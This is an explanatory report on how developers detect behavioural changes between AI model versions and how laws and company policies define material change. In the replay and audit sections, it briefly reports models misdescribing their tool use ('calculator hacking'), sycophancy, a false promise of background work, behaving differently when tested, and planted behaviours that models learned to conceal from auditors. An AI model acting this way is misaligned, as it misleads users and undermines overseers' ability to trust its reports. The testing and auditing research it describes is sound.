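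Even a test on the right task can miss a fault if it records only whether the answer is correct overall. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a small manual trial in which one Claude model wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Either fault could stop a customer's software from working. Developers can catch such faults by writing a separate test for each requirement that the software depends on.

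Combinations of changes are harder to test than single changes. OpenAI's training changes had looked good individually, and Anthropic's length limit caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Ten changes can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more, far too many to test. Developers can test the finished combination, as OpenAI did, but that helps only if one of the tests measures what has gone wrong. An average score across skills can also hide damage to one of them. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, additions meant to improve a prompt had different effects on different skills, such as producing strictly formatted data and citing sources.

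A fault can even improve some measurements, as it did with user ratings for GPT-4o. In Claude Code, lower effort meant shorter waits and the length limit meant less text, so both changes would have looked like improvements in a canary release that mainly tracked speed and cost. A slower rollout would have affected fewer people, but somebody would still have had to measure the quality of the work.

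### Replaying real conversations

Developers can find problems that nobody thought to test for by trying a new model on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to do this. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, and has the new model replace the old model's last answer. Other AI models search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the familiar ones.

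The number of conversations matters because many faults are rare. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 messages, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. A replay of 100,000 messages should include about ten. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models and compared its forecasts with how often the released models misbehaved. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7.

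Replay was best at predicting large changes. In 13 cases where the rate of a forbidden kind of content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's usual tests, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 7 times.

For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed little. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have occurred because the test set-up did not match the live service closely enough, and OpenAI should be able to improve that match.

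Finding calculator hacking was also the method's main success. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' search for unfamiliar misbehaviour found it when they later replayed conversations with that model. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before the release. But it was fairly common, and it was the only new misbehaviour of this type that the researchers knew of in the period, so the result is weak evidence of how many subtler problems the search would miss.

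Models also rarely recognise replay as a test, which is an advantage because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent may edit files or send messages, and an unreleased model could do real damage. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files and a record of the earlier session. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

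Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

Replay might have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only if the models that read the answers had flagged it as a problem. It would probably have missed the Claude Code fault that deleted earlier reasoning unless it had also reproduced the harness and the hour-long pause.

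### Describing the differences between two versions

A developer can also ask an AI model to compare the two versions' answers without telling it what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two versions the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. One model listed the differences within each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar differences. A model then summarized each group in a sentence, and a judge checked those sentences against answers to 500 new prompts.

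Researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. They confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. That change would matter to a customer whose software displays only plain text.

The method also found most of the problems in a model that the researchers had trained to give risky financial advice, but it failed on one they had trained to assume that every user was a woman. Few of the prompts called for responses that would reveal this assumption, and the model's responses never stated it.

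In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) added a stricter check. After one model has described a difference, a second model reads new, unlabelled answers and has to use the description to tell the versions apart. The researchers keep only the descriptions that pass a statistical test with false discovery control.

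To test this, they secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the comparison four times for each. In all 144 runs, at least one description matched the persona. The personas were deliberate and fairly obvious changes, so subtle ones may be harder to find.

The same check found a side effect in a Llama model after an update of ten facts, one of them about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model began to bring up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts. A standard set of yes-or-no questions had shown almost no change.

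The choice of prompts largely determines what such a comparison can find. Pope and colleagues tested a model trained to forget Harry Potter. They confirmed none of 135 suspected differences when they used prompts about personality and values. With prompts that asked the model to complete factual passages, they confirmed about 10 of 50, including an increase in wrong or unfinished answers. Generating and checking each suspected difference cost about nine cents, so a developer could afford to try several sets of prompts.

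Comparing two models' internal workings may reveal a difference that never shows up in their answers. Anthropic is developing a tool for this, but warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features, and someone then has to work out which ones matter.

### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one AI model makes up situations and talks to the model under test, often over many turns, while another grades the conversations. Anthropic has used its audit program, Petri, on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to notice the test. Since the third version, an audit can include the assistant's real system prompt and harness. Two of the three Claude Code problems came from those parts, so an audit of the model alone could not have found them.

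Researchers measure how much such audits miss by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the auditor can identify it. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single AI investigator succeeded in 13 percent of its attempts at one such test, and that it tended to fixate on its first idea. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42 percent.

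*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it had learned not to admit to. An investigator that could only chat with the models and then had ten guesses was right 35.5 percent of the time. With the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, the rate rose to 58 percent. With summaries of Petri's standard scenarios instead, it fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. The two rates from 2025 and 2026 come from different puzzles, so they don't show how fast audits are improving.

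The results behind these averages varied widely between behaviours. The investigator reliably identified flattery just by chatting, because the flattery showed in ordinary answers. With Petri's summaries, it discovered a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. An audit of this kind would therefore have had a reasonable chance of detecting the change in GPT-4o. For a planted concern with animal welfare, however, the summaries reduced successes from 60 to 37. A developer would do better to combine several kinds of audit than to look for a single best one.

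A problem is easier to detect when someone already suspects it. An agent described in the 2025 work builds a test for any behaviour that researchers name, and its tests correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it in 88 percent of runs. Testers said that GPT-4o felt off, and if anyone had formed a more specific suspicion, such an agent could have built a test for it before the release.

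### Reading users' reactions

Some problems emerge only after a release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and then to judge whether ChatGPT was at fault. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have meant only certain cells. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and kept the user waiting for hours.

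The method also reproduced known differences between versions, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o, which suggests it could detect unannounced changes. More capable models performed the task better, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3 and o1.

Searching for unhappy users shares a weakness with the A/B test of April 2025. People who enjoy flattery may not become unhappy during the conversation, even if the advice harms them later. So a developer also needs to check a random sample of conversations that seem to have gone well.

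### Removing changes one at a time

Once a developer knows that an update has done harm, it has to find the part responsible. Trying each change separately on the old version may not help, as this example with two new instructions shows:

| Instructions in the prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80% |
| Only the first | 80% |
| Only the second | 80% |
| Both | 77% |

Two instructions can each look harmless when a tester adds them separately to the old prompt, but lower the score by 3 points when the new prompt includes both. Removing either one restores the 3 points. Testing a prompt with parts removed is called ablation, and Anthropic used it to find the damage from a length limit in Claude Code. The company plans to continue these tests and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

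Ablation can fail if two instructions each cause the same damage independently, because removing one leaves the other in place. The tester then has to remove them together. Ablation can also require many runs. Checking a 20-line prompt means testing the original and 20 versions with one line removed, and at 870 tasks each, that comes to 18,270 attempts. The tester also has to correct for false alarms across the 20 comparisons.

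Removing one change from a model's training is more expensive still, since it may require training the model again. OpenAI found a cheaper way to trace why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often. Two thirds of the mentions came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 percent of all answers, so goblins appeared nearly 80 times as often per answer there as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76 percent of the datasets, and the habit had spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began to test it.

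## When do laws and company policies treat a change as material?

Once a developer knows what has changed, it may have a legal duty to test the assistant again or publish information about the change. A new habit of mentioning goblins, for example, is unlikely to create such a duty, because the rules on changes to AI mostly concern safety. Many of these rules depend on a phrase such as "substantially modified" or "materially changed", and the developer usually decides, at least at first, whether a change is large enough.

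### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or performs a safety function in a machine. Before selling one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself.

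Under *Article 3* of the Act, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider must then repeat the assessment. Suppose a provider has assessed an assistant for ranking job applications. An unplanned update that made the rankings less accurate than the provider had declared could affect compliance. Selling the assistant as a way to choose employees for promotion would alter its purpose, even if the model stayed the same.

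Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, has a lower threshold. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but don't override its articles. The difference in threshold matters because a provider often can't know whether an update affects compliance until it has tested the new version.

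Under the recital, changes to a system that continues to learn after release also don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the original conformity assessment. Most assistants don't learn this way, and their developers release new versions from time to time instead. But the definition in Article 3 excludes all planned changes, so a provider could try to include its future updates in the first assessment. It would have to describe them precisely enough to be assessed, and a general intention to improve the model would hardly be enough.

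The duty can also fall on a customer. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system legally becomes its provider. A company also becomes the provider if it gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes case studies of a recruitment system and of a general-purpose system that gains the ability to act by itself.

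None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but technical standards were late and national authorities had not finished setting up the bodies that check compliance. The EU cited both delays in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

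### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed way of exempting planned changes. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device. Under 2024 FDA guidance on devices that use AI, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

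For example, the plan for a program that detects fractures in X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided each new version detects at least 92 percent of the fractures in a fixed test. The plan would not allow the manufacturer to release a version that detected only 90 percent. A version also designed to detect tumours would fall outside the plan however well it performed, and would probably need a new application.

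The manufacturer still decides whether a particular update fits the plan, but the regulator approves the limits before anyone knows the test results. This makes a bad result harder to explain away. The method suits a device with one measurable job, but a general assistant has thousands of uses, and its developer can't list an acceptable error rate for each.

### One third of the original computing power

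A separate part of the AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Many companies train these models further for their own purposes, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when such a company becomes the provider of a new model.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful models). The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any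 other.

The modifying company does this calculation itself. If the result exceeds the threshold, the company takes on a provider's duties, but only for its modification, which it has to document. The Commission expects this to be rare, and its *General FAQ* describes the circumstances as exceptional.

The threshold never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by that company counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI could therefore retrain one of its models for months without creating a new model under this test.

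Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Updating just ten facts changed unrelated answers from the Llama model that Pope and colleagues examined. A similarly small amount of training could remove a model's safeguards while using far less than a third of the original computing power.

### Model reports under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice covers changes by the original developer. It is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

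The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. One example in the Code is a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to, whether from further training, additional tools or more computing power for each answer. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Other examples include new uses, serious incidents and better test methods that cast doubt on the original results. The signatory is the first to judge whether an update is needed, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act.

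For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will come out within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the signatory has already assessed and found acceptable.

To qualify as similarly safe or safer, a model must not create new kinds of serious risk. Apart from negligible differences, it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, because these measure abilities that someone could misuse. It must also have no known differences from the reference model in design, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

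A short benchmark could easily miss a small increase in such an ability, because ruling out a change of a few points can take hundreds of items.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one signatory applies these rules. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Its first exemption from updating a report applies if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed". This is wider than the Code's exemption, which requires that the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed at all. OpenAI may also run quicker tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

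### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a "frontier model" with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

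California's law doesn't define "substantially modified." Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the same update could require a report from one company and not from another. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to explain how they decide when a new one is needed.

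OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, but the document contains no test for "substantially modified". The closest passages are the conditions for updating a report under EU law and the triggers for quicker tests. Anthropic announced a separate document in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The announcement also proposed a national law that would require developers to update their published safety information when models were "substantially modified", but it didn't define the phrase either.

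Outsiders may find it hard to show that a company has broken its own rules. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its own framework required, while OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. A dispute over whether an update was "substantial" would be even harder to settle if the company had published no clear test.

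California's AB 2013, a generative AI law mentioned in the opening summary of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), uses a similar phrase. It requires developers to publish information about their training data for each new system and each "substantial modification", which it defines as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. Because AB 2013 concerns whole systems and services, it can cover changes outside the model.

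New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger as SB 53. It requires a similar report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new state office will be able to make rules to implement the law. The office could therefore define what counts as a substantial modification.

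### Companies' own safety policies

AI companies had rules about change before these laws existed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023, and later versions include a precise trigger and a much looser one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full risk assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. One of two ways to meet that condition was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. For example, doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the training methods would count as a fourfold increase. Anthropic planned to estimate the increase from the model's performance on relevant tasks, so the measure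 depended on performance even though its unit was computing power.

The other way was through an accumulation of six months' worth of further training and better elicitation, including better prompts and software around the model. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no good way to measure the effect of these improvements. It originally allowed only three months, but found that this made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

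In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below certain danger levels, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having reached the danger level and strengthen its protections. The chief executive and a designated safety officer made the decision.

Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, was still the current policy in December. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. It does not tie these reports to new releases. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis in two situations:

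- It releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either by acting against people's intentions in important settings or by automating research. The analysis is then due within 30 days.

The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". It covers changes to safeguards as well as models. If Anthropic weakens a safety filter that it described in a Risk Report, it has to record the change if it is noteworthy and will generally disclose it in the next report.

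OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its rules on what a model could help someone do. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, OpenAI can't release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must be in place even during development. The framework covers new models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and significant new features that make an earlier assessment out of date. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

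Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed intervals. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The September 2025 version requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and another for any later version of the model that the company judges to have meaningful new capabilities or to perform materially better.

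### Computing power, capability or time

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a rule based on computing power lets it know early whether it has a duty. Under SB 53, state officials are to consider this advantage when they review the definition of a frontier model. They are also to consider whether outsiders can check the answer, which outsiders often can't do because companies rarely publish their computing figures. Such a rule also doesn't cover any improvement that needs no training.

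A rule based on capability comes closer to what matters, but its result depends on how good the tests are. Weak elicitation can make a model seem safer than it is, so OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

Whether a change counts as material also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company reassesses risks only after a rise of 10 points on some test, and releases five updates that each add 3 points. If it compares each update with the one before, none of them will trigger a new assessment. If it compares each with the last version it assessed, the fourth will, because the total rise is then 12 points. Anthropic's current policy uses the second kind of comparison, since its baseline moves only when the company has published a new risk analysis.

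A deadline catches gradual improvement without anyone having to measure it, but a lot can change before the deadline. At the pace Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, six months of progress adds about 7 points to scores on its capabilities index, more than the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. A deadline therefore works best as a backstop for a capability rule, and both the Code of Practice and Anthropic's policy combine the two. Some researchers propose measuring changes in behaviour directly instead.

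### A new tool for an unchanged model

Suppose a large developer gives its assistant a tool for using a web browser in which the user is already logged in. The assistant can now send emails, fill in forms and buy things, though the model's weights haven't changed. One of the developer's customers has a product, built on the assistant, that ranks job applicants and can now use the tool to look them up online.

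| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does the new tool trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | For the recruitment product, if the tool was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose |
| European Commission's computing threshold | In use | No |
| EU Code of Practice | In use by signatories | Yes, if the tool materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable |
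| California's SB 53 | In force | Probably not, but it depends on the developer's own test |
| California's AB 2013 | In force | Yes, if the tool materially changes what the system does |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Probably not, unless state rules include tools |
| US change control plans | In force for medical devices | Not here; in a device, the tool would have to be part of the plan |
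| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Replaced | Not by itself, though it would count towards the six months of improvements |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | In use | Perhaps at once, if Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable; otherwise in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's two frameworks | In use | Yes, if the tool materially increases risk or makes an earlier assessment out of date |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Latest version described here | Perhaps, if the company counts the tool as a meaningful new capability of the model |

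It is unclear whether adding a tool, such as a browser, counts as modifying a model under SB 53. The law defines an AI model broadly, as "an engineered or machine-based system", which could include the tool. But elsewhere it distinguishes a frontier model from the "other software" that someone combines with it. On that reading, adding a tool doesn't modify the model. A developer could still choose to count important new tools in its own test for material changes.

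AB 2013's duty doesn't fit this change very well. The developer would have to make sure its published information about training data was up to date, even though the email tool involved no new training data. Customers who read that information would not learn that the assistant can now send emails.

In the recruitment example, the developer made the change, but the duty under the AI Act would fall on the customer, because the customer is the provider of the recruitment product. The customer would have to work out whether looking up applicants online affects accuracy or human oversight. It could avoid a new assessment by switching the tool off, but only if the developer allowed this and told it about the tool in time.

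The rules also differ greatly in timing. The Code of Practice would require a new assessment before the release if the tool materially undermined the developer's case that the risks were acceptable. Under Anthropic's policy, a tool that did not call for a separate analysis could wait for the next Risk Report. Each report describes the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later. A tool released just after one report's cut-off date might therefore not appear in a regular report for about seven months.

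## How could a threshold for material change be set from behaviour?

Most of the rules above leave the developer to decide what "significantly" or "materially" means. Several researchers have proposed measuring the change instead. A tester would run the same tests on the old and new versions and turn the results into a number, and the developer would act when that number passed a limit. The proposals differ in what they measure and in what the developer must do.

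### Comparing profiles of ability

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) asked when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. They treat change in behaviour as one of several factors and suggest ways to measure it.

Their preferred method estimates a model's ability in four broad areas before and after the modification, using test items rated for difficulty. It then adds up the differences, whether they are gains or losses:

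distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + …

This is called the L1 distance. Suppose one update raises an ability by 3 points and a later update raises a different ability by 4. The L1 distance is 7, the sum of the two steps. The straight-line distance would be 5, and a measure that recorded just the largest change would give 4. With L1, a developer can't make a large change look smaller by splitting it into several updates, as long as no ability rises and then falls.

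### Comparing individual answers

A tester can also compare the two versions' answers question by question. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, because accurate models agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

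CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two versions choose the same option on 95 percent of a set of four-option questions. If both are right 90 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) / 3, or 0.813. The second term is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. CAPA is then 0.73. If both are right only half the time, chance agreement is 0.333 and CAPA is 0.925. Unlike the flip rate, CAPA also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as a change.

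The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Goel and colleagues designed it to compare different models, and when it is used to test for updates, it can give an unchanged model a score of 0, the same as for two unrelated models. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.7 and each of the three wrong ones 0.1, on every question. Observed agreement between this model and an exact copy is 0.52, and chance agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A tester would therefore have to score the old version against itself first, or use the simpler version of CAPA that uses only the chosen answers.

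Comparing ability profiles and comparing individual answers can give opposite results. Two versions may have the same abilities but fail on different questions. Or a new version may give the same answers as the old one up to some level of difficulty and do far better just above it, which changes few answers but raises the ability estimate a lot. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks, and because results for individual answers depend heavily on which benchmark is used. A company that uses an assistant for one fixed job might reasonably prefer to compare answers on its own tasks.

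### Predicting change from the retraining

Because thorough testing takes time and money, Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered predicting the change in behaviour from how the developer modified the model. Possible predictors are the modification's cost, computing power and strength, and the amount and variety of training data. The Commission's limit of one third of the original computing power is a rule of this kind.

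No single factor predicts how much every kind of modification will change a model's behaviour. For example, storing weights with less precision needs no training data but can still change a model's answers. Some training methods adjust only a small share of the weights and so use much less computing power than full retraining. Adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, so the same amount of computing power can have very different effects.

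The study therefore proposes compressing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, measuring how far each model's profile moves, and checking whether the number of bits predicts the distance. If it does, a regulator could turn a limit on behaviour into a limit on compression. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with the few methods that developers use most.

They set no numerical limit because they see the choice as mainly a matter of policy, and because they had no data on how many modified models would count as new under each possible limit. Their method also covers only the model. New tools and better prompts don't change the weights, so the browser tool in the earlier example would not count as a change.

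### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall include the rest of the assistant. They would replace the phrase "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous ability that was absent before | Evaluate the model fully again |
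| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit, or the assistant follows required formats more or less often | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search component, routing, tools, computing budget for each answer, or the way text is split into tokens | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Several earlier cases would have set off one of these. In 2023, GPT-4 almost entirely stopped following a format for yes-or-no answers, which was drift. Anthropic's 25-word limit in Claude Code was a component change, which the company would have had to disclose even though its tests showed no harm. The new browser tool would also be one.

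The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it needs no measurement. But it only works if the developer knows about the change, so it can miss accidental ones such as OpenAI's cut to Extended thinking, which regular drift tests might have revealed sooner. It also sets no minimum size for a change, so correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt would count. That is tolerable for a log that specialists consult, but not for notices sent to every user.

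Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative. They leave open which behaviours should matter and how to calibrate the limit for drift. They also expect developers to resist, because fixed thresholds raise costs, expose companies to audits and reduce their freedom to make changes. They reply that aviation, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, although the risks are not identical.

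Outsiders would also need to be able to check the results, but some companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who benchmark AI models in good faith for research, audits or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company.

### Disclosing changes within an approved level

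An update can leave an assistant good enough to stay in use and still disrupt people's work. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for such cases that builds on an earlier idea about when an AI system remains the same system. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) describes a system by its function and a list of commitments, such as keeping accuracy above 90 percent. The system's results on these commitments determine its level. In a simple example, accuracy of at least 90 percent puts a system at the top level, 70 to 90 percent at a middle level, and anything lower at the bottom level.

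Under Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal, the provider chooses the measures before release and records the results as a baseline. If an update moves the system to another level, the provider may have to correct the system, restore the old version or have the system assessed again. If the level stays the same, the provider calculates the distance between the new results and the baseline, and discloses the update if it exceeds a threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley compare change within a level to an engine that still runs but vibrates more and more.

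The L1 distance is the simplest choice here too. Suppose an assistant's approved level requires it to complete at least 85 percent of tasks, use the required format in at least 85 percent of answers, and wrongly refuse at most 10 percent of requests. Suppose also that the threshold for disclosure is an L1 distance of 0.06.

| Measure | At release | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
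| Tasks completed | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Answers in the required format | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Requests wrongly refused | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Distance** | | | **0.08** |

The assistant stays within its approved level and completes more tasks than before, but the provider has to disclose the update. The notice matters to a customer whose software reads the answers automatically, because the share of answers in the wrong format has doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

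### Which earlier version to compare with

Small updates can add up here too, as in the earlier example of risk assessments. Suppose that the provider makes five updates instead, and that each lowers the share of correctly formatted answers by 0.02 and changes nothing else:

| Update | Correct format | Distance from the previous version | Distance from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
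| 2 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.02 | **0.08** |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.02 | **0.10** |

Only the distance from release, which Ferrario and Hatherley use, passes the threshold. It passes at the fourth update, and by the fifth the share of badly formatted answers has tripled.

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the same problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They measured the share of ill patients that the software identified and the share of healthy patients that it cleared. They allowed a new version to be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

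In one simulation, the developer proposed versions that were each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. In another, the versions improved for a while and then went through repeated declines and recoveries. The table gives the approximate final score, which was nearly the same on both measures:

| New versions had to be acceptable compared with | Steady decline (started at 79%) | Ups and downs (started at 70%) |
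|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The first version | 78% | 75% |
| Every version approved so far | 78% | 80% |

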